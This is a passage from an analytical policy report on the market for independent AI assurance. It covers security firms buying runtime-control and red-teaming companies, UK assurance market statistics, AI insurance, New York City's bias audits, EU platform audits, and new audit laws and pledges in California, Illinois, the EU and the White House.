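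These sales do not make the products dependent on AI developers. Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* reports that F5 can now offer protection that works with any model, which is a selling point for customers who use several. A large parent can also annoy a developer at less risk to itself, but it may not care enough to do so. F5 expected CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue, so a public fight over model safety would bring it trouble for little gain. Palo Alto Networks has more at stake. It says its AI security product passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of going on general sale, the fastest growth of any product in its history.

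OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is more troubling for independence. Promptfoo makes tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. It had raised $23 million and employed just over 20 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools. When OpenAI announced the deal in March 2026, it said the tests would be integrated directly into Frontier, its platform for building and running business agents. A company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now depends on a tool owned by one of the two competitors.

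Promptfoo's open-source tool reduces the problem, since anyone can inspect the code or make their own version, and OpenAI promised to keep developing it. But OpenAI employs the people who know the tool best and can decide which new tests to write. Other AI developers are doing security deals too. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller developer, among the companies behind October's significant deals.

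The cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell filters and monitoring alongside the models they host. Google is itself a frontier developer, so when a customer runs Google's model on Google's cloud with Google's filter, no independent party checks the system.

### If many customers shared one gateway

A supplier could gain leverage over developers if enough of their customers used its product. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model was worth $900 million to its developer, which would accept a $100 million safeguard if refusing would cost it more than one-ninth of its profits. Suppose customers who provide 30% of those profits use the same gateway, and its supplier starts blocking the model by default until the developer adds the safeguard, though customers can turn the block off. If customers who account for 40% of the profits from this group leave the block on, the developer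 loses 12% of its total profits, or $108 million, and should add the safeguard. If they account for only 20%, it loses $54 million and can ignore the supplier.

Most customers would probably switch the block off, because they bought the gateway to use the model. Gentler pressure might work better. Palo Alto Networks says its gateway sends each request to the best model for the job. A supplier that counted safety when choosing the best model could move business from one developer to another without blocking anything. The supplier could also publish how often each model attempted forbidden actions, if its customers let it combine their data.

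Customers who disliked the new settings could leave fairly easily. Palo Alto Networks advertises that its gateway takes minimal effort to install, and its competitors' gateways may be similar. Moving rules and records would be harder, but a shared language such as Cisco's could make that easier if other suppliers adopted it.

Bundling is the greater threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Frontier is meant to ensure each agent has appropriate guardrails and data access. A company that uses only OpenAI's models may see no reason to pay someone else for similar protection, but one that uses models from four developers has a better reason, since it would otherwise have to maintain four sets of rules.

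Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a problem for every supplier. Doubleword's *Control Layer* describes a product that adds user accounts and access rules to models a company hosts itself, which otherwise have no authentication. So a gateway can cover these models just as well, but only if the company chooses to install one. Blocking a developer's model might push customers toward an open-weight model with no controls.

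### If cloud platforms required a control

A cloud platform could refuse to host any agent that lacked an approved runtime control. Such a rule would be harder to escape, because moving a large company's data and software to another cloud can take months or years. Platforms sometimes exclude AI products already. In September 2026, TechSpot reported that Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's too. Amazon did not need a regulator's permission, although this concerned its shop rather than its cloud, and it had commercial reasons to keep rivals' agents away from its customers.

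Developers could partly avoid a cloud company's conditions by selling directly to businesses, as OpenAI does with Frontier. But they rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which could attach conditions to that too, even when it is used for training. This is the only commercial route that might influence decisions made before release, but cloud companies are unlikely to take it because the developers are among their largest customers.

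Cloud providers have an advantage over developers in controlling how open-weight models are used, because developers can't enforce safeguards after the download. A provider can require controls on the open-weight models it offers as a service. It knows less about what customers run on rented machines, and nothing about what they run on their own machines.

However well this worked, the cloud company would hold most of the leverage. An independent supplier would gain some only if the cloud company required a control from an outside firm and let that firm set the minimum rules. A cloud company that sells its own filters has little reason to do so.

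### If a law or an insurer required an independent control

A legislature could require companies to put an independent runtime control on agents that do dangerous or valuable work, such as moving large sums of money, and an insurer could make this a condition of cover. Either could solve the bundling problem by ruling out controls that belong to the model's developer. A bank using OpenAI's models, for example, could not then meet the requirement with OpenAI's own tools.

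Customers could still shop around. If the rule required only that a control exist, they would look for a cheap and lenient one, as some buyers of SOC 2 reports do, or install a strict one and set it to record violations without blocking them. A common minimum standard would help, just as UL's standards limit what manufacturers gain by changing laboratories. The standard would have to cover the settings as well as the software, and someone would have to check them.

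The requirement could apply whichever model a company used, so a law-abiding bank could not avoid it by switching to an open-weight model. A criminal group running a downloaded model would ignore the law and would not buy insurance. The rule would bind the companies that deploy models but would leave developers free to train and release what they liked. It would pressure developers only if their models triggered the controls so often that customers went elsewhere. To reach training and internal use, a law would have to give an outside body a key to systems like Control Room.

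## Surveys and market data on who buys AI assurance

Most buyers of AI assurance are not frontier developers. In Britain, which has the best data, specialist providers sell mainly to financial companies, life science firms and drug makers, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. These customers use AI systems and want to know whether they work, or to show someone else that they have checked. Such customers could give assurance providers some of the leverage they lack over developers, because a developer can dismiss an evaluator more easily than it can ignore its customers. But the customers would have to refuse products that had not been independently checked.

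### Counting the firms

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people on this work and added £1.01 billion of value to the economy. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services, so it is less than revenue. The estimates were apparently made under a contract that ended in March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023), so they describe the market before evaluators began working inside frontier developers.

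Only 84 of the firms specialized in AI assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 were companies that used AI and did assurance work in-house. Nearly half the firms were developers or in-house users, so DSIT's definition covers much more than independent checking. DSIT also left out nonprofits and universities because they do not sell commercial services, so a British equivalent of METR would not be counted.

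The specialists added £0.36 billion of value, an average of about £4.3 million each. Most were small or very small companies, so a few larger ones probably produced much of the total. Under the honesty condition described earlier, a small firm would find it hard to refuse a large client.

Much of what these firms sell could not stop a deployment. DSIT separates their technical tools for assessing AI systems from their advice, training and help with procedures. A consultant who helps a bank write its AI policy counts toward the £1.01 billion but never has to tell the bank that a system has failed. Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in 2024.

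A year later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported 161 UK-based assurance firms from the same research and described third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. The gap between 161 and 524 shows how much the industry's size depends on which firms are counted.

Growth is equally hard to measure. An official study in 2023 found only 17 specialists, but some of the rise to 84 may reflect a more thorough search. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports a similar rise in a narrower category, from 66 AI security providers in one study to 111 in the next. For the whole assurance market, DSIT projected in 2024 that value added would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued. In 2025 it projected more than £18.8 billion if Britain removed barriers to adopting AI. The first figure implies growth of about 18%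 a year and the second about 30%, so the forecasts reflect their assumptions more than the industry itself.

### Comparing assurance firms with developers

At 2024 exchange rates, the British specialists' value added was about $460 million. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, eight times as much, and about $13 billion in 2025. Revenue and value added are different measures, and the British figure excludes assurance firms in other countries, but the specialists would still be far smaller than the developers after adjusting for both.

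The assurance industry is also small compared with the rest of British technology. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the AI sector's value added at £11.8 billion, about 33 times that of specialist assurance firms. British cybersecurity firms earned £14.7 billion in the latest year covered by DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, which shows how large a mature checking and protection business can become.

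A single developer can change these proportions. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation is at least $400 million a year, nearly as much as the value that all 84 British specialist assurance firms added to the economy in 2024. If the plan goes ahead, much of the money for checking frontier models will come from a frontier developer and one of its business partners.

However, an assurance provider's size is a poor measure of its leverage. The rating agency DBRS affected companies' borrowing costs with only 41 analysts, while accounting firms sell large numbers of SOC 2 reports without much effect on how their clients behave. A small evaluator would have more leverage than a large consultancy if a developer needed the evaluator's approval but could ignore the consultancy's advice.

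An evaluator's size affects how well it can do the work. Evaluating a frontier model takes computing power and staff whom developers would also like to hire, and the evaluator needs enough money to survive losing a client or a lawsuit.

### What buyers want

DSIT's report also drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior business leaders, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Nearly all the business leaders surveyed knew of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%). Companies already use both for other purposes. Only 62% knew of bias audits, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The survey measured familiarity, so it does not show how many of the leaders' companies had ever paid an outsider to check an AI system.

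Most users of assurance were trying to protect their reputations. This could help evaluators who publish their findings, because companies will want to avoid a bad report. But it also gives companies a reason to buy whichever check looks best for the least effort. Members of the public said they often judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks, and did not want much detail about how a check worked. Such a market could support certificates that reveal almost nothing, as in Lizzeri's model.

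Members of the public in focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. Yet developers were the largest group of assurance suppliers. DSIT thought this might be because they could see how their models worked and outsiders could not. Companies sometimes refuse to give assurance providers information because they fear exposing trade secrets or have other priorities. Some also worry about sharing too much because there is no agreement on what information an assessor needs.

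Even buyers who want evidence about an AI system may not get it. According to WiredGov, a 2026 workshop on AI purchasing run by the trade association techUK found that buyers rarely asked for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, because most purchasing staff could not interpret them. Buyers also lacked the knowledge or bargaining power to demand better disclosure. Resaro and Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that AI vendors lose nothing by refusing to provide independent evidence. Resaro sells such evidence, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim fits the workshop's findings.

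### What providers say is holding them back

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025 for *Going pro?*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The interviewees worked in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. Most supply assurance or set its rules, so their accounts of what buyers want are secondhand.

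The interviewees agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems, but disagreed about which activities this involved and even what "audit" meant. They thought a good team needed technical, legal and risk management skills, which one person would rarely have. Many also wanted someone to certify assurance professionals, and many suggested their own organization. One interviewee said that some certificates for assessors imply real ability while others "just look nice", and that it was hard to tell which were which. Certificates for products can have the same weakness.

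Interviewees were similarly divided on standards. Some wanted them because they would make checks more consistent, while others thought they narrowed an assessment too much. A standard that only requires a company to have a risk process is simple to check but easy to satisfy with paperwork. Judging whether the process works takes expertise, and two competent assessors may disagree.

One interviewee's consulting firm asked a smaller supplier to go through a demanding certification, which then helped the supplier win business from the firm's competitors. This is good evidence that a large customer can impose a check on a small supplier. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where the supplier is often bigger than the customer and has few close competitors.

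The British government's response has so far focused more on assessors than on their clients. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT chose to build a profession first, with a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills. It judged the market too immature to accredit whole firms or certify their methods. A year later, BCS, the British computing institute, was chairing the consortium responsible for this work, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Better-qualified auditors would help, but they would still need access from reluctant clients.

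### Why demand is low

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concluded in March 2026 that companies were buying less independent assurance than its value justified. This conclusion is informed opinion rather than a measurement of the market. The Partnership, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, based it on consultations through 2025, with guidance from a working group. The group's members, listed in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, included people from Microsoft, Mastercard, civil society groups and several assurance firms.

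The Partnership thought that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand for assurance, but found all three too weak, partly because companies knew little about AI risks or independent assurance, did not know what regulators expected, and worried about exposing their systems. At a workshop in Glasgow, its staff asked attendees which policies looked most promising. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that, of the 76 who answered, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. People who attend an assurance workshop are likely to favor laws that create work for assurers, so the poll is better evidence of what the industry hopes for than of which policies would succeed.

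Providers also told Pratt that customers requested monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Yet security companies are paying hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire makers of runtime controls. Customers probably buy monitoring as security software and do not think of it as assurance, which would explain the difference. If so, the people who choose it will want it to stop attacks on their company, and may care much less about whether the model is safe for anyone else.

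Researchers also disagree about whether demand or supply is the problem. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says supply lags behind possible demand, while Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance lags behind supply. Both can be true, because many companies might buy assurance if they understood the risks and trusted the assessors, but they don't yet, so some providers lack customers. DSIT put the gap between the market's current turnover and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, which suggests that nobody knows how much companies would pay.

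### Insurers as customers and enforcers

Insurers might make companies take AI assessments seriously. An insurer that covers an AI system loses money when the system causes harm, so it has reason to want an honest assessment, and it can charge more or refuse cover if the system does badly. Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories' first laboratory for much the same reason. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, report that Miranda Bogen and Tina Park have argued that private insurance can work as an alternative form of governance. Bogen also objected that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior on their own, and insurance is one possible way to give companies a reason to act on the testers' findings.

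Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites a survey in which 63% of executives wanted insurance against AI risks, but saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to buying it. Carrier Management (2025) describes a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. The association found high demand but warned insurers about adverse selection, meaning that the companies keenest to buy may be those most likely to claim. If insurers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they must charge everyone the same, so careful companies find the price too high and the careless ones remain.

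Independent assessments could solve that problem by helping insurers tell the two apart. But insurers need reliable assessments before they can price AI risk, and assessors need demand from insurers before they can grow. For this reason, the Partnership on AI concluded that insurance was "not a ready-made lever", though it expected insurance to help more in the long run.

Most existing insurance policies are "silent" on AI, meaning that they neither mention nor exclude it, according to *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026). A company with silent cover may assume it is insured and see no need for an assessment. Policies are starting to address AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A company whose policy includes such a clause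 has to bear the risk itself, stop using the AI or buy separate cover.

Start-ups are selling that separate cover. Wahl works for one of them, Armilla, which offers liability insurance to companies that use AI and performance warranties to those that sell it. A policy that Armilla launched with Lloyd's underwriters in 2025 can pay out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers insurance linked to an audit against it.

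An insurer that also assesses the product is less tempted than Strausz's certifier to pass a bad one, because it pays if the product fails. But start-ups like these usually sell policies backed by larger insurers. The start-up earns a commission on each policy while the larger insurer bears most of the losses, so the start-up could profit from being lenient until the insurer noticed. Armilla says insurance is one of the most powerful tools for rewarding careful use of AI, but it has not shown that its customers cause less harm than similar companies without its policies.

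Insurance discounts may also be too small to persuade an ordinary company to buy an audit. If a company pays $200,000 a year for AI insurance and gets a 15% discount for an independent audit, it saves $30,000, which would not by itself justify a $50,000 audit. Insurers would have more influence if they refused to insure companies without an audit and those companies' customers required them to have insurance.

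### How little of a catastrophe an insurer would pay for

For frontier developers, the main problem is that insurers limit how much they will pay. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Anthropic settled with authors over copyright that year for $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million figure, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

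An insurer has little reason to prevent losses above its limit. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $10 million a year, but an insurer that would pay at most $300 million would have an expected loss of only $300,000. An audit that cost $1 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $150,000. The insurer would not pay for the audit, and would probably not risk losing a valuable client by insisting on it.

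There is no clear public example of an insurer making a frontier developer delay or change a release. Developers have kept releasing models with insurance cover that is small compared with their possible liabilities. The Partnership on AI points out that insurance mainly addresses legal liability. A developer's liability insurer has no reason to worry about harms that a court would not make the developer pay for.

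### Lessons from cyber insurance

Supporters of cyber insurance once hoped it would make companies protect their computers better. An insurer would inspect a company's defenses, charge less for good ones and learn from claims which precautions worked. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined more than 200 cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They found that insurers asked applicants about some security practices but often based prices mainly on simple facts such as a company's revenue and industry. In a 2020 review, Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore found little evidence that insurance had become an effective way of governing cybersecurity.

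One reason was that insurers had little data on which precautions prevented losses, and attackers changed their methods before the data could accumulate. Another was that the business was profitable and growing, so an insurer with demanding conditions could lose customers to one with a shorter questionnaire. Such customers are also shopping for a lenient checker, although an insurer bears some of the cost of its leniency.

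After ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised prices and increasingly refused to cover companies without precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Insurers could impose basic security once they had lost enough money and knew of a simple precaution worth requiring. AI insurers might do the same for frequent, measurable failures, such as chatbots that give customers wrong prices. But waiting for claims to show which precautions work would be a very bad approach to rare catastrophes.

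techUK's *AI insurance in practice*, which reports the views of a panel of practitioners, similarly describes an immature market in which many risks are hard to quantify. The panel considered cyber insurance's failures as relevant as its successes.

### New York City's bias audits

Some companies buy AI assurance because the law requires it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. As DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains, employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. According to DSIT, British companies seeking AI assurance increasingly look to this law.

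The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software scored 0.3 could post the result and continue using it, unless someone brought a case under a separate discrimination law. The result can embarrass the employer or serve as evidence in such a case.

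In *Null Compliance*, published in early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers without audit reports had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used the kind of software it covers. Employers also had wide discretion to decide that their software contributed too little to hiring decisions for the law to apply, and outsiders could not tell whether they were right. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that an employer was breaking the law or that the law did not apply to it.

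The discretion also affects which results the public sees, because an employer with a bad ratio has more reason than one with a good ratio to decide that the law does not cover its software. The posted audits could therefore show better ratios than are typical of the software in use, even if every auditor did honest work.

Enforcement did not fix this. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported on the city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints.

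According to the comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency found it especially hard to identify violations when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit. Relying on complaints makes this worse, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Like Gujarat's regulator, the agency had no good way to find companies that avoided legally required audits.

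The agency accepted most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since the period the comptroller examined. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The first years still show that a legal duty to buy audits can create very little demand when nobody checks who has bought one.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

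The European Union's Digital Services Act has a much stronger audit requirement. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of how well it meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, publish the report, and explain within a month how it will respond to the recommendations or why it rejects them.

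The first reports came out in late 2024, with both positive and negative findings. A platform receives a negative overall opinion if it fails even one of the duties the auditor examined, so readers have to work through long reports to tell whether a company had one minor failing or many serious ones. For some of the broadest duties, such as reducing risks to elections, the Act also gives auditors no number to measure against, so they have to rely on judgment much more than they do with New York's impact ratio.

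It is harder to tell whether the audits changed what platforms do. Platforms' published responses list improvements, but these may have been prompted by the European Commission, which was investigating several of the same companies at the time and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The clearest changes followed the Commission's own cases. In August 2024, for example, TikTok permanently withdrew an EU program that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission opened proceedings and before any platform had published its first audit.

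X was slower to change. In July 2024, the Commission told X it had preliminarily found that the platform's blue check marks misled users and that its advertising records were inadequate. X published its first audit later that year, but the Commission still fined it €120 million in December 2025 for these and other failings.

The table compares insurers with auditors under these two laws.

| Power | AI insurer | New York bias auditor | Digital Services Act auditor |
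|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | What the applicant agrees to supply | Data from the employer or software vendor | Legal right to relevant data and premises |
| Publication without consent | No | The employer must post a summary of the results | The platform must publish the report, but can remove confidential details |
| Setting the test | Yes, unless a rival asks for less | No, the city sets the calculation | The law sets the duties, and the auditor chooses many of the methods |
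| Stopping deployment | Only if the customer cannot operate without cover | No | No, but the Commission can use the findings in its own cases |
| Tenure | No, the customer can change insurers | No, the employer chooses | No, the platform chooses |

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues feared that only the four largest accounting firms could meet the European requirements, and said that this was "pretty much what's happened so far". Exceptions include Wikipedia's first auditor, the assurance specialist Holistic AI. The Act bars an auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before and after the audit, but the auditor can still sell unrelated work such as tax advice. An auditor that wants to keep that work has a reason to stay on good terms with the platform, even though the platform must publish the audit report.

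## What laws and official pledges give to outside verifiers

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until July 1. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and people. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examined the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It also reported that OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

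No outside evaluator has done anything comparable. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 whatever METR's evaluation of it found.

An executive order from the same month had described only a voluntary framework, in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare called the result licensing in practice. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would see the details of how the government vets models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the government's test is or whether it treats companies alike.

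The federal government already has the power to stop a frontier model. Several laws, pledges and proposals could pass some of that power to private verifiers.

### The idea of a market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known case for sharing it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that governments lacked the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that wrote their own rules would lack legitimacy. Their scheme divides the work:

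1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. It requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The private regulators write the detailed rules, and compete to find better or cheaper ways of meeting the government's target.

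Together, the licensed regulators would have leverage, because a company that none of them accepted could not operate legally. But companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government watch the results and have the power to withdraw a regulator's license.

That answer is convincing for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a bad regulator could go years without a visible failure. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a game-theory model to study how a government should pay private regulators. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior could backfire, because companies would adjust to how closely the regulators were looking. They recommended paying regulators unless the government finds that they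 missed something they should have caught. The government would need enough expertise to find those mistakes, but the scheme is based on the assumption that it lacks that expertise.

No government has created a full regulatory market for AI. California came closest in the early drafts of a bill called SB 813.

### How California's certifiers lost their power to certify

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), sponsored SB 813. Fathom's version of the idea is gentler than Hadfield and Clark's, because companies would volunteer for verification and receive some legal protection in return. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill changed:

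1. In an early draft, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. They could certify AI models and decertify those that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury or damage to property, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.
2. The next version put a state commission in charge and renamed the certifiers IVOs. The power to certify and the legal protection both disappeared.
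3. By June 2026, the commission's main job was to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it. IVOs would have specialized in the second.
4. The final version dropped the commission too. It tells an existing state agency to work out, by January 1, 2028, how to designate IVOs.

The legal protection was the part most likely to give certifiers leverage. Suppose a developer faces $500 million in claims and has a 40% chance of losing, which a certificate would cut to 20%. The certificate would be worth $100 million to the developer, so a certifier could demand a safeguard costing up to that amount by threatening to withdraw it. However, the developer could switch to a less strict certifier. Injured people would also find it harder to win their cases, even if the certifier had been careless. Supporters of the presumption could reply that claimants could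 still overturn it with good evidence, and that few companies would volunteer for certification without a reward.

The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives developers almost no reward for being audited. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Courts could probably have considered an audit anyway. The clause also applies whether or not the company passed the audit. If a developer commissioned an audit and ignored its warnings, the people suing could use the report against the developer, so a cautious lawyer might advise against having one.

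Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule is half of the remedy that Bolton and colleagues proposed for rating agencies, and SB 813 omits the other half, compulsory publication. An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but it does not have to report its findings about any client.

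The agency must also set out when it will suspend or remove an IVO, considering matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. This may protect buyers from bad verifiers, but it gives good verifiers no protection from their clients.

SB 813 follows several failed attempts to require AI audits in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists some of them. An earlier draft of SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the law in 2025. They also took audits out of a law on companion chatbots, and the governor vetoed another chatbot bill, one version of which had included audits. By July 2026, California had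 not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

Business groups told the legislature that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had neither common standards nor a way to discipline bad auditors. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest. If so, SB 813 is a sensible first step, and a requirement to use IVOs could follow. But some of the same groups also objected to the framework. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to oversee standards for every industry, and TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that each state was designing a different system.

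For now, California relies mostly on government bodies to check what frontier developers tell it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting public authorities verify their claims. The report adds that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so private evaluators may get more work even if they have no formal role in the decisions.

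Other states have been cautious too. TechNet's letter mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut under Senate Bill 5. Virginia has directed officials to study IVOs. The study may lead to a licensing system, but for now it gives developers there no new reason to hire a verifier.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to MINT Research. The bill requires each large frontier developer to commission a yearly audit and to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

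The committee's analysis of SB 813 also sets out the terms of these audits. The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In its report, the auditor must explain whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

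Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can see these auditors' reports, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer. An official who doubts the summary could read the auditor's report. This would be a big improvement on the British committee's recent experience with Anthropic, which refused to give the committee the full version of METR's assessment.

However, the developer largely decides what standard it is audited against. If its framework promises two rounds of tests for biological risks each year and the developer completes only one, the auditor can report the failure. But if the framework promises too little, the developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The auditor can recommend better ways to comply, but it cannot strengthen a weak framework itself. It also cannot delay a release, and the developer can hire a different auditor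 the following year.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. They may want outside audits, but their support also suggests they did not expect the auditors to cause them much trouble.

### External evaluators under the EU's code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives outside evaluators a role before a model is released. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

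Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can skip outside evaluation if it can show that the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- It can also go ahead if it looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

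The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it weakens their bargaining position. Suppose the only two qualified groups insist on the right to publish and the developer refuses. If the developer can present this as a failed search, it can release the model without them. The EU's AI Office could object, but it would have to judge whether the developer's terms were fair.

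Even when evaluators assess a model, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can overrule the developer and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access for them. These experts would be in a stronger position than evaluators hired by a developer, because the developer could not choose or dismiss them, but they would still only advise the Commission, which makes the decision. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

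### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord that Anthropic signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, is much shorter than any of these laws. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that it has four substantive points and is under 400 words long. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also signed, but Microsoft did not.

Each company that signed the accord promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent auditor to assess whether they worked, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

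The accord at first had no deadlines. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and on December 3 it agreed on dates with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
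| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

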